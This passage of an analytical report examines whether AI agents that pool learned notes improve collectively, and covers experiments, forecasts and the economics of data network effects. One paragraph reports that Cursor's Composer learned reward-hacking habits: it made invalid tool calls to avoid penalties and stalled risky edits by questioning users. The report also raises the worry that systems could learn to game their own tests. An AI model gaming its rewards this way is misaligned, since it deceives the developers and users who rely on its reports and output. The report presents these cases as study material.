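Sharing produced much larger gains in an experiment where agents changed more than their notes. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite the program around a frozen model, including its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. The system keeps an archive of agent versions. In each round, it selects two versions that combine high scores with unusual strengths, then pools records of how each changed its code and how each failed on a task. Each version uses the pooled records to write an improved successor.

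In the comparison without sharing, one version at a time wrote a successor using only its own records. The researchers ran this for twice as many rounds so both methods produced the same number of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects, the best agent solved 71.0% of the problems with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%.

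Weng and colleagues traced part of the difference to tools that the agents had written for themselves. They identified nine that improved scores. The best sharing agent had eight, and the best isolated agent had five. The four it lacked had all appeared elsewhere in the isolated experiment, but in separate lines of descent, so they could not spread. Sharing also sped up repairs. When the researchers planted a bug in an agent's code, a sharing pair fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for an agent working alone. The sharing agent could study the records of a healthy relative.

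These gains of 14 and 20 points are not estimates of what users would gain from pooled memory. The agents were variants in a single experiment, all working on the same benchmark, and there were no users whose needs or preferences could conflict. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, and the main comparison seems to use only one run of each method. The isolated agents also followed the design of the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, so the two methods may differ in how they chose parent agents as well as in whether agents shared.

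Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since rated the SWE-bench benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had earlier found in an audit that some of its tests reject correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Both methods were run on the same tests, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than either score, and the Polyglot results show a gap in the same direction.

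### Copilot's memory of a shared repository

GitHub Copilot's repository memory, a form of deployment memory, provides evidence from real users. In one of GitHub's examples, a project's version number must match across three files. Copilot detects this while reviewing an experienced developer's change and stores the fact with the three locations. If a newer colleague later updates only one of the files, Copilot can point out the other two.

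Copilot can add such facts only when working for people with write access, and it checks each fact against the code before using it. If the code contradicts the fact, Copilot stores a corrected version. If the fact holds and proves useful, Copilot saves it again, which restarts its 28-day expiry period. According to GitHub (2026), when Copilot asks a user for permission to save an entry, the request shows whether the entry will be private or visible to everyone who contributes to the repository.

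GitHub A/B tested the memory by giving it to some developers' agents and not others. Developers merged 90% of the code changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed with memory, and 83% of those it proposed without. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. GitHub reports that both differences are highly statistically significant, though it gives no sample sizes.

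The coding result is strong evidence that memory helps, but it doesn't show how much sharing adds, because the comparison was with no memory. At the time, all of Copilot's memory belonged to repositories, and it did not store personal preferences until May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026). Even so, an agent could have learned a repository's facts from the same developer's earlier sessions. Someone who works alone on a project gets the full benefit of repository memory without sharing anything. The 7-point gain therefore combines what agents learned from a developer's own work with what they learned from colleagues' work, in unknown proportions.

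GitHub also planted false memories in test repositories. These contradicted the code and cited locations that were irrelevant or did not exist. GitHub reports that the agents caught and corrected them in every case, but does not give the number of cases. A false memory that cites nothing relevant is fairly easy to catch, so the test is weaker evidence that agents would catch subtler ones. The method also depends on code to check the memories against. A general procedure from another company's agents could not be checked this way, so the system would have to try it out, as SkillClaw does overnight.

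### What no study has measured

To measure how much pooling helps in practice, a study would need real users and a comparison with agents that learn alone, and none of the studies so far has both.

| Study | Who shared lessons | Real users | Compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 20 to 56 simulated users | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 clients | No | Yes |
| Lan and colleagues | 10 clients | No | Yes |
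| Lin and colleagues | 5 clients | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 simulated users | No | No |
| Weng and colleagues | Variants of an agent, two at a time | No | Yes |
| GitHub | People working on the same repository | Yes | No |

GitHub's users share only with others who work on the same code. None of these studies covers real customers whose agents learn from strangers at other organisations, although that is the main case a restriction on pooled memory would affect.

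The experiments also involve far fewer agents than a commercial product would. Yang and colleagues note that sharing among even tens or hundreds of agents has yet to be studied. With millions of users, a pool would cover many more rare tasks, but it would also contain more duplicates, more mistakes and more procedures that suit only some people. The experiments do not show whether the wider coverage would outweigh these problems. The next section covers what people have inferred about fleets of that size.

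No one has tracked the gain from sharing over months. The service benchmark gave each simulated user an average of about 14 tasks, which is a few days' work for a busy agent. Over a longer period, a user's own memory would cover more of their tasks, so sharing should add less. New software and new kinds of work would counteract this by making old lessons useless.

Local coverage among real users, meaning the share of their requests that their agents already have experience of, may be the most useful missing number. If it is 95%, most people would lose little from restrictions on pooled memory. If it is 40%, they could lose a lot, provided that the pooled lessons are good. Companies that run agents with memory could estimate it from their own records. GitHub could go further and add a third group to its A/B test, in which each developer's agent reads only the facts from that developer's own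 sessions.

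## Whether shared learning makes a deployed model a continuously improving collective

In experiments with small groups, agents that share what they learn usually do a few percentage points better than agents that learn alone. Some people expect far more from millions of copies of a deployed model. They argue that if each copy learned from all the others' work, the copies together would resemble a single worker with experience of almost every job, and would keep improving as long as people used them. The idea is older than today's language models, and the people who developed it mostly had in mind a more powerful way of sharing than written notes.

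### Where the argument comes from

Early writing on digital minds mostly assumed that copies would diverge. As Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe that work, two copies would start with the same memories but have no special way to share anything new. Sotala and Valpola considered an alternative, a "coalesced mind" made by merging two or more separate minds.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds. Programs could pick up each other's skills by swapping data files, whereas people need long training. A billion copies of one program could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Bostrom adds that this requires a standard format, which some pairs of machine minds would not share. Written notes largely avoid that problem, because any language model can read them. The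 three models that Yang and colleagues tested could all use each other's skills.

Bostrom also defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current system across many very general domains. By his standard, neither adding 50% to the world's population nor giving scholars a better way to exchange information at conferences would be nearly enough to create one. A shared library that adds a few points to an agent's scores falls far short of this standard, though it could still keep improving.

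Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, based his version on how computers store knowledge. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he says that what an analogue computer learns can depend on the quirks of its hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. Another machine can acquire that knowledge only through slow imitation. Thousands of identical digital agents, by contrast, can study different data and combine what they learn by averaging. The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of his abstract specifies that they average their weight changes.

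Geoffrey Hinton estimates, in an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections would exchange around a trillion bits. A 500-word note holds about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits of plain text, so one exchange would move as many bits as about 40 million notes. A bit of weight change and a bit of English aren't equally useful, but the gap is still very large. Hinton's examples, GPT-4 and Gemini, acquired most of their knowledge in training, and copies of a model no longer exchange weight changes once a developer freezes and releases it.

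Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, argued that language models made poor employees because they lacked *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving with practice. Once developers gave models this ability, copies working throughout the economy could "amalgamate their learnings", and one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought this might look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without further progress in algorithms.

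Patel was describing a technology that did not yet exist. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. In a reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. Agents that keep notes are already on sale, but neither forecast was about them.

### What has to be true for notes

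The argument applies to external memory only if copies do varied work, lessons from one user's work help with another's, sharing those lessons takes few resources, and the gains compound. Any popular agent does varied work, since it has users in many occupations. But the more the copies' jobs differ, the less of one copy's experience is relevant to another.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example that counts against easy transfer of learning between workplaces. A biologist told him and an AI researcher that her work had recently involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objected that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that a separate training process for every such task in every laboratory wouldn't be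 worth building. He thinks people underrate how much of most jobs consists of skills specific to a company or setting. Because laboratories prepare slides differently, a pooled note about another laboratory's slides could mislead the biologist's agent.

Copying a note is very easy, but finding the right one is harder. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of searching the same library of web-navigation lessons: ranking all the lessons by similarity to the task, and looking first for lessons from the same website. Searching by website first gave better results regardless of how many lessons the agent was allowed to read. With both methods, as the agent read more lessons, a smaller share of them came from the right site. Averaged weights would avoid this problem because each copy of the model would already contain the combined changes and wouldn't need to look anything up.

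### A worked example with assumed numbers

Suppose an agent's error falls with experience like this:

error(n) = n^(−0.2)

Here n is the number of relevant past tasks, and the error is relative to that of an agent with one such task. The exponent is assumed for illustration. If a user's agent has 100 relevant past tasks, its error is 0.40. If 10,000 such users pool their experience, n is one million and the error is 0.063, less than a sixth as large.

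Now suppose that half of the user's error comes from gaps in knowledge that doesn't transfer, such as where the analyst's firm keeps its reports. Only her own experience reduces that half:

0.5 × 100^(−0.2) + 0.5 × 1,000,000^(−0.2) = 0.23

| Users in the pool, with 100 experiences each | Error if everything transfers | Error if half depends on local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
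| 100 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.21 |

When half the error is local, no pool can bring the total error below 0.20. The first 100 users supply about 60% of the possible improvement, so a large customer could get much of the benefit by sharing only among its own staff.

If everything transfers, pooling 10,000 users removes 84% of the error, but this figure depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of −0.1, pooling would remove 60%, and with −0.5 it would remove 99%. No study has measured the exponent for pooled memory.

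The calculation also assumes that every experience in the pool is relevant. If only one in a hundred of other people's experiences helps, the pool of 10,000 users reduces the error about as much as a pool of 100 would, to 0.16 instead of 0.063.

Users who start with more experience gain less from sharing. A user with 10,000 relevant experiences has an error of 0.16, and joining 10,000 equally experienced users would lower it by 0.13, compared with 0.34 for the user who starts with 100. This fits the finding that sharing helps most where local coverage is low.

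The least realistic assumption is probably that extra experience never hurts. The unedited pools in the previous section gave poor results, so a real curve could flatten early or even turn upwards.

### Accumulating lessons and getting better at learning

In the example so far, pooling makes experience accumulate faster, but progress still slows. Suppose the 10,000 users together add a million experiences each month. If everything transfers, the error is 0.063 after one month and 0.038 after twelve, by which time it is falling by less than 2% a month. A single agent adding 100 experiences a month would need more than 800 years to match the pool's error after one month.

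With self-reinforcing improvement, a better library would make the system better at improving the library, perhaps by helping it find the causes of failures or test its edits. If this made each month's experience worth 1.5 times as much as the previous month's, the error would be 0.021 after twelve months and would keep falling by about 8% a month, instead of falling more slowly over time.

Bostrom offers a simple way to think about the two cases:

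rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the accumulation case, effort stays roughly constant while the easy lessons run out, so progress slows. With self-reinforcement, effort grows as the system improves, and progress speeds up if effort grows faster than recalcitrance.

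Bostrom also defines a "crossover", after which a system's own actions drive most of its improvement. Taken literally, this definition means SkillClaw's library has already passed the crossover, because software writes and approves all the edits. But the scores mostly levelled off within days, so a system can drive its own improvement without that improvement speeding up.

In SkillClaw's update rule, S′ = Φ(S, T), the library S changed, but Ma and colleagues kept the same model throughout and report no improvement in Φ, the editing process. Better skills may help indirectly by letting agents get further into a task and uncover new problems, which would make the next day's trajectories T more informative. Ma and colleagues designed the loop with this effect in mind but didn't measure it separately.

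The robot system Uni-Skill detects when it lacks a skill and bases a new one on annotated video. Zhou and colleagues regard this as expanding a skill library, which they distinguish from a mature ability to revise existing skills. Improving that ability would be a further step.

The self-rewriting agents that Weng and colleagues studied come closer to self-reinforcement, because a better coder could write a better successor. But a higher final score doesn't show that each generation improved more easily than the last.

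Patel's forecast depends only on accumulation, provided that agents learn quickly and their lessons transfer widely. A fleet that learned every job would transform the economy even if it never got better at learning. The fear that pooled memory would make a fleet improve at an ever-increasing rate depends on self-reinforcement. Experiments so far give modest evidence that pooling speeds up accumulation, and none shows self-reinforcement through notes.

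Steady improvement in the product would not settle the question, since the product could improve in the same way if the number of sessions grew by half each month. A better test would give the editing program the same set of sessions twice, once with an early library and once with a later one, and compare the quality of the edits. The score would have to be trustworthy. In his reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says AIs are worse than people at judging their own success in a way that stays reliable when they optimise against that judgement. If they can't do this, a self-improving library could become better at passing its own tests without becoming more useful.

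### What the millionth agent adds

Patel expects diminishing returns too. He writes that each of the first thousand agents working as consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see something important that all the others had missed. He suggests that improvement might follow a power law in the number of agents, the kind of curve used in the worked example.

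On that curve, if everything transfers, the thousandth user to join lowers each person's error by about 0.00002, and the millionth by about 0.000000005, a benefit 4,000 times smaller. But the millionth user's contribution reaches a thousand times as many people, so the total benefit across all users falls only by a factor of four, from 0.02 to 0.005. Returns therefore diminish much less for the fleet than for each user.

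Average performance also reveals little about rare tasks. Suppose a software fault occurs once in a million tasks. An agent with 100 past tasks has almost certainly never seen it. A pool of 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including it, a pool of a million has a 63% chance, and a pool of ten million almost certainly includes it. If much of a job's value comes from handling such cases, even a very large fleet could keep learning useful things.

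However, a collective can see a rare problem without learning to solve it. The one agent that encountered the problem may have failed, or succeeded by luck. A system like SkillClaw tests edits on tasks from the day's sessions, so it may have no suitable task for testing a rare lesson. And the lesson helps only if the next agent with that problem finds it among millions of others.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, had a similar dispute about human science. One estimated that the number of scientists had grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, with no increase in the number of significant advances. He blamed limited attention, because a field's researchers can read only so many papers. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made, because each of his experiments had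 been much harder than the last. Informal estimates and personal experience can't settle the question, but the two explanations have different implications for agents. If attention is the limit, software that can search every lesson might avoid the problem, at least until search becomes the limit, but if the easy discoveries run out, sharing would only use them up sooner.

### The saxophone problem

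Patel's best-known argument against relying on notes is about learning the saxophone. A student who has never played tries once, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, tries, adds to them and leaves. Patel first used the example in June 2025. He returned to it in 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, arguing that even an infinite line of students could not write notes that would let the next beginner play proficiently at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain or, in a model's case, the weights.

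If Patel is right about skills, pooling notes won't help much, even if they come from a million beginners. He also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation he and the agent had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it. A pooled lesson may be summarised several times by programs that never saw the original task, and each summary could lose the reason for a step.

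The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that the comparison understates what software can do. An agent can access millions of words, write new tools, and give parts of a task to other agents. The same student can also retry from exactly the same mental state as often as needed. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. For the lost optimisation, he suggests recording the reason in the code, where the agent would see it before making a change.

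The robot example is a good reason to think of external memory as more than advice. A script stored in a skill can do things that the model could not do reliably by following written instructions. But a person or agent has to write a working script, and many skills are hard to turn into scripts.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues without experiments that text in the model's input, combined with memory, can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives this some support, reporting that the amount of text models can take in at once has grown about thirtyfold a year and that the best models are getting much better at using it. But it warns that very long inputs will be slow and expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

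The saxophone example also fits a language model less well, because Patel's students are beginners and a language model has already learned a great deal in training. For many office tasks, a closer comparison is a professional clarinettist who picks up a saxophone with a page of advice. The notes can supply missing details, even if they couldn't teach music from scratch. In one custom-built test by Ma and colleagues, a stored skill raised the score on a basic information-extraction task from 21.7% to 69.6%, which seems more like filling in details than teaching a new ability. The biologist's slides are a harder case, because she may not be able to write down everything she uses to recognise a macrophage.

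### The limit set by the frozen model

How much notes can do also depends on the model that reads them. In the notation from the first section, the agent's chance of taking an action, π, is a weighted average of the frozen model's chances, p, after reading each record. It therefore can't be higher than the highest of them:

π(a | s, M) ≤ max_c p(a | s, c)

If the best note in the library gets the model to take the right action 70% of the time, adding a billion worse notes can't raise that limit. Only a better note can, and if no possible note would get the model above 70%, a larger library won't either.

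Suppose that in the worked example, 0.2 of the error comes from tasks the model can't do whatever notes it has, and only the remaining 0.8 falls with experience. The single user's error is then 0.52 and the pool's is 0.25, even if everything transfers. If half of the part that can fall is local, the pool's error is 0.38. Pooling still helps, but much less than in the original example, where it cut the error from 0.40 to 0.063. The frozen model may also limit which lessons enter the library, since a model that can't tell why a task failed will struggle to write a useful lesson about it.

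A frozen model limits what its notes can do, but tools weaken this limit because a stored script can do part of the work outside the model. Developers also replace their models every few months and can keep the old library, so a product can improve in jumps when a new model arrives and more gradually between releases.

The other way to get around the limit is to turn pooled experience into weight changes. Patel describes researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind model", which would learn from them in batches. This is much closer to Hinton's averaging than to a shared notebook. Patel thinks merging many users' separately updated weights into one model may be harder than updating one user's weights, though he expects developers to solve it.

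People disagree about how soon this will happen and how much it matters. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another LessWrong post, notes that what a model learns in a conversation doesn't currently carry over into its weights, but argues that methods for doing this may be closer than people assume. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* replies that AI progress can continue on its current path without the kind of continual learning Patel describes. Even with a working method, the collective might not improve quickly, because, as Greenblatt points out, learning from few examples might take a great deal of computing power.

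A ban on changing weights after release would stop Millidge's hive mind. But a company could still pool trajectories while its model stayed frozen, then train its next model on them.

### Practice takes time

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can't become good at most things without practising them in the real world. The internet has a lot of writing about negotiation, for example, but few step-by-step records of people negotiating. Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because some information exists only once real customers or opponents respond. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed fears that an AI improving itself in isolation would get better at its tests and little else. He admits that he often makes his claims flippantly, and the essay relies on a series of arguments with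 little direct data.

His argument makes pooled memory look more important in one way, because deployed agents would gather the kind of experience he says developers lack. But the system would lose much of that experience by turning it into notes, which would give advice about a task rather than record how it was done. Reed prepares for a twelve-hour board game by reading strategy threads and planning his turns, but says his plans are almost useless within five minutes of play. Keeping full trajectories, or scripts that worked, would preserve more of the experience than short lessons do, but would require more storage and increase privacy risks.

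The wait for outcomes also limits how fast pooled learning can improve a model. Suppose 10,000 agents each start a negotiation that takes six months. They have no final outcomes to learn from until the six months are up, and then they have 10,000. Agents that use those lessons must wait another six months to find out whether they helped. The fleet gets far more evidence from each round than a single agent would, but only two rounds a year. On coding tasks that an automatic test can check in minutes, it could complete thousands of rounds a year.

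## Why companies want to pool what their agents learn

A company can have good commercial reasons to pool what its agents learn, even if each lesson adds little. Customers compare similar products, so a small lead can win sales, and each sale brings in more experience to learn from. Economists have studied this cycle in older products, such as maps, thermostats and search engines.

### Learning across users and within one user

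*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two ways a product can improve with use. In *across-user learning*, what a company learns from some customers improves the product for all of them, as when Google Maps predicts traffic better because more drivers use it. In *within-user learning*, the product improves only for the customer it learned from, as when a Nest thermostat learns a household's preferred temperatures. Pooled memory is a form of across-user learning. Per-user memory is a form of within-user learning, and so is deployment memory if the customer is a whole organisation.

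Their model has two companies, an incumbent and an entrant, which compete on price for the same customers in every period. To a customer, company i's product is worth:

value_i = s_i + f_i(N_i)

Here s is the product's worth without any learning, N is the company's relevant experience, and f is how much that experience adds. N includes all the company's past sales under across-user learning, but only its past sales to the given customer under within-user learning. Either company will sell below cost now if the experience it gains will bring in enough profit later.

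Whether companies learn across users or within each user's data, the winner is the one that would create more value in the long run, with future value discounted. An entrant with less data can therefore win if it learns faster or has more left to learn. But the winner earns more from learning across users.

An example based on their formulas shows why. Suppose the two products are equally good before any learning, learning adds $100 a year to a product's value, and a company learns everything in its first year of sales. Everyone values a dollar received a year from now at 90 cents today. The incumbent has finished learning and the entrant hasn't started.

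With within-user learning, a customer who switches companies loses $100 of value in the first year. After that, both companies know her equally well, and competition forces them to sell to her at cost. The incumbent can therefore charge her at most $10 a year above cost without losing her, because those extra payments are worth $100 today, the same amount she would lose by switching.

With across-user learning, the entrant learns almost nothing from one customer who switches, because it needs experience from the whole market. She would lose $100 a year until the others switched too. The incumbent can therefore charge each customer $100 a year above cost, ten times as much.

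The model is deliberately simple, with only two companies. In these versions, all the customers are alike and buy from the same company. Real customers often use several agents, which would limit what any provider could charge.

Combining the two kinds of learning creates a further advantage, even if the product is free and anyone can switch at any time. A customer whose provider is getting to know her won't want to start over later, so she prefers the provider she expects others to choose. If everyone expects the incumbent to stay popular, they may all stay with it even if the entrant's product is better. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this. An agent with both a private memory and a pooled library could too.

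### Evidence from Yahoo! searches

Learning about each user and learning across users can also strengthen each other. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) studied searches on Yahoo! and found that having more data on each user made learning across users more efficient. When someone clicks on a result, a search engine that knows that person's history can recommend the same page to similar people rather than to everyone.

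In *Data Network Effects*, an earlier draft, Schaefer and Sapi (2019) analysed about 80 million searches from 32 days in the summer of 2010. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top unpaid result. For keywords with an initial success rate of 25% and 10,000 searches in the sample, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points if users had long histories and by about 4.8 points if they had short ones. Extra searches brought diminishing returns.

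Yahoo! did not assign users to keywords at random, so results for keywords that attract frequent users may have improved faster for other reasons. Ranking web pages is also a much narrower task than office work. Still, the mechanism could apply to agents. If an agent fails to save the analyst's report, a provider that knows how her firm organises its folders can better judge whether the shared skill is wrong or her setup is unusual.

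The length of user histories matters for competition. *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020) points out that a search engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with just as many users. Similarly, an established agent provider could learn more from each new session than a recent entrant could.

### What pooling offers a company that sells agents

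New customers judge an agent in its first weeks, when its memory of their work is empty. A provider with a pooled library can give them an agent that already knows the common procedures. Pooling also reduces the work of correcting errors, as with the port number in the Slack case. With per-user memory alone, every agent would have had to find the number itself, unless an engineer noticed the problem and fixed it centrally.

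A rival can license the same model and hire similar engineers, but it can't easily get another company's records of its customers at work. But in *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright argue that policymakers tend to overestimate this kind of advantage. A rival can buy data elsewhere or write better algorithms, and a few large business customers may supply all the data it needs. In many products, learning also levels off after relatively few customers, much as SkillClaw's scores did in its small experiment.

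Written lessons are also a weak commercial advantage because they can leak. If a company sends a skill to every user's agent, some users will be able to read it, and one of them could pass it to a competitor. Lessons stored in a model's weights are much harder to copy. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) argue that a model that really learns from deployment grows in value over time in a way that text-based systems cannot. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so they have a stake in the idea. They also acknowledge its drawbacks, including that a constantly changing model is hard to audit.

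Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, already retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and turns users' reactions into reward signals, which it uses to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

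In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are small, but the evidence comes from real users, unlike most of the evidence on pooled notes. The tests compared new versions of the model with old ones, so they can't show how much of a user's gain came from other people's sessions and how much came from their own.

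Learning from users also taught the model some bad habits. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they scored the model. Until they did, the bad habits affected everyone who used the latest version.

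### Patel's predictions and current practice

In August 2026, Patel predicted how AI companies would behave once models could keep learning from their work. He was thinking mainly of weight updates like Cursor's. Some of his predictions can be compared with what companies already do.

He expects the advantage of being ahead to grow, because the best model would attract more users and harder work, and feedback from both would improve it further. He also expects companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from use, that delay would mean four months of lost learning, and a competitor with a weaker model could gain ground by releasing it earlier.

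Pooled notes should create less of this pressure than weight updates do. While a company holds back a new model, customers keep using the old one, and lessons from their sessions can go into a library that the new model will read. The company would miss only what the new, stronger model could have learned from tasks the old one can't do.

Patel also predicts that companies will subsidise customers who let models learn from their sessions, especially sessions of difficult and valuable work. He compares this to Google giving away search. Small subsidies of this kind already exist. In December 2024, OpenAI launched a programme that gave participating organisations up to 11 million free tokens a day, only 1 million of them for its larger models, if they shared their prompts and the model's answers. In *Good News! Extended*, OpenAI continued the programme beyond April 2025 and promised 30 days'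 notice before ending it. In a later forum post, *I don't see complimentary daily tokens*, a customer quoted similar allowances for GPT-5 models.

Anthropic has made a similar offer. Its *About the Development Partner Program* explains that organisations can volunteer their sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, to improve the company's services, including by training models. Anthropic gave members a discount on tokens until the end of July 2025, or until they left the programme if that was sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect this material mainly to improve their models, but a company building a shared library of notes would be offering customers much the same bargain.

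Patel's harsher prediction is that companies may withhold their best models from businesses that refuse to share. Current terms mostly let businesses keep their data out of training. As of January 2026, OpenAI promised business customers that it would not train on their data by default, and Anthropic makes a similar promise for its commercial products. OpenAI does not offer the data-sharing setting to Enterprise customers, whose work may be among the most valuable to learn from.

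According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may use their code, prompts and editing actions to train its models. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, found the same training policy in place on September 9, 2026.

Companies could change these terms if learning from use became much more valuable. A provider well ahead of its rivals could do this most easily, because customers who objected would have no equally good alternative.

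### Why customers hold back

Businesses have several reasons to refuse. The most obvious is confidentiality, since a session may contain source code, customer records or unannounced plans. Removing names doesn't always solve this. If a bank's agents start producing lessons about valuing shipping companies, a reader might guess that the bank is preparing to buy one.

*Digital Hermits*, by Miklós-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, models what happens as a company gets better at inferring sensitive information from harmless data. In the model, more new users share nothing and more share everything, probably because sharing only harmless data no longer offers much protection. If businesses behaved the same way, a pooled library would draw on a narrower group of customers, and banks and hospitals might contribute little to it.

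Competition between customers is another obstacle. Suppose two insurers use the same agent, and one spends months correcting how it handles flood claims. With a pooled library, the other insurer's agent could have those corrections on its first day. Each insurer would like the other's lessons without giving away its own. If customers all reasoned this way, the pool would contain few valuable lessons, even though they might all be better off sharing. Subsidies are one way around this. A provider could also limit access to contributors, or exclude lessons in areas where its customers compete.

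The third concern is lock-in. Patel notes that a developer can now start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's. Once an agent has months of experience with a business, he argues, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, and the provider could charge much more. This lock-in comes from the memory the agent builds for that customer, so a business that refuses to let the provider pool its sessions can still become dependent on the provider, even though it avoids teaching its competitors.

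### What a per-user-only rule would do

A rule that allowed per-user memory and restricted pooled memory would address the worries about confidentiality and competitors. It would mainly disadvantage new customers and small ones, who accumulate memory slowly.

If the rule also allowed deployment memory, an accounting firm with 5,000 employees could still get much of the benefit by pooling lessons among its own staff, as the earlier worked example suggested, but a firm with five could not. The rule could therefore give large businesses an advantage over smaller competitors. Allowing only individual memory would remove this advantage, but employees could then no longer share even simple facts through the agent's memory, such as the location of the finance folder.

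Small customers would be worse off still if providers moved from notes to personalised weights. Patel estimates that running a separate version of a model for one person could use computing power 100 times less efficiently than running one version for thousands of simultaneous requests. Notes avoid this problem because everyone's agent can use the same weights. Individuals can therefore afford per-user learning mainly while it stays in external memory.

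It is less clear whether the rule would weaken large providers. They would lose a source of profit, but their rivals would also lose a way to catch up. Hagiu and Wright make this point about privacy policies that slow learning. Such policies don't affect an incumbent that has already learned all it needs, but they leave an entrant that still has to learn further behind.

The effect depends on what happens to existing libraries. Suppose the $100 of learning in the earlier example comes entirely from a pooled library, which the incumbent has and the entrant doesn't. The table shows how much better the entrant's product would have to be in other respects to win the market.

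| Rule | Extra value the entrant must offer |
|---|---|
| No restriction on pooling | $10 a year |
| No new pooling, but the incumbent keeps its library | $100 a year |
| No pooling, and the incumbent must delete its library | $0 |

Without a restriction on pooling, the entrant would be at a disadvantage for only a year, because after a year of sales its own library would be just as good. If the rule stopped new pooling but let the incumbent keep its library, the disadvantage would shrink only as the old lessons became outdated. A rule meant to limit powerful providers could therefore protect them for some time.

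Deleting the library would put the companies on equal terms, but the product would be worth $100 a year less. Whether customers would bear that loss depends on competition. In the example, the incumbent was charging customers the full $100 for the benefit, so they would be no worse off without it. If several providers had equally good libraries, competition would have kept them from charging extra for the benefit, so customers would lose the full $100.

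Large providers can also learn by paying people to test their agents or by studying how their own employees use them, while a smaller company may have to rely more on its customers. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a task with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost $0.44 on average, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code using Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. It isn't clear how much of Composer's success comes from user data, but a rule broad enough to cover Cursor's retraining could take away one way smaller companies compete with the developers of the largest models.

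Rules could instead require large providers to share their pooled lessons with rivals. In Hagiu and Wright's model, such a policy never reduces the total value created and sometimes increases it, but it can leave customers worse off. An entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to attract customers with low prices now, so the incumbent can charge more until the sharing happens.

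A per-user-only rule would remove one reason to stay with a popular provider, because other people's use would no longer improve the product. It would leave switching costs in place, because the agent's memory of each customer would still grow. In the example with within-user learning, the two companies would compete for a customer who had never used either of them by offering her the first year at $90 below cost. The winner would charge her $10 above cost every year after that.

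The rule could even make it harder to switch providers. If the analyst's firm switched after two years, the new agent would have to learn both the common procedures and the firm's own, whereas an agent with a pooled library would already know the common ones.

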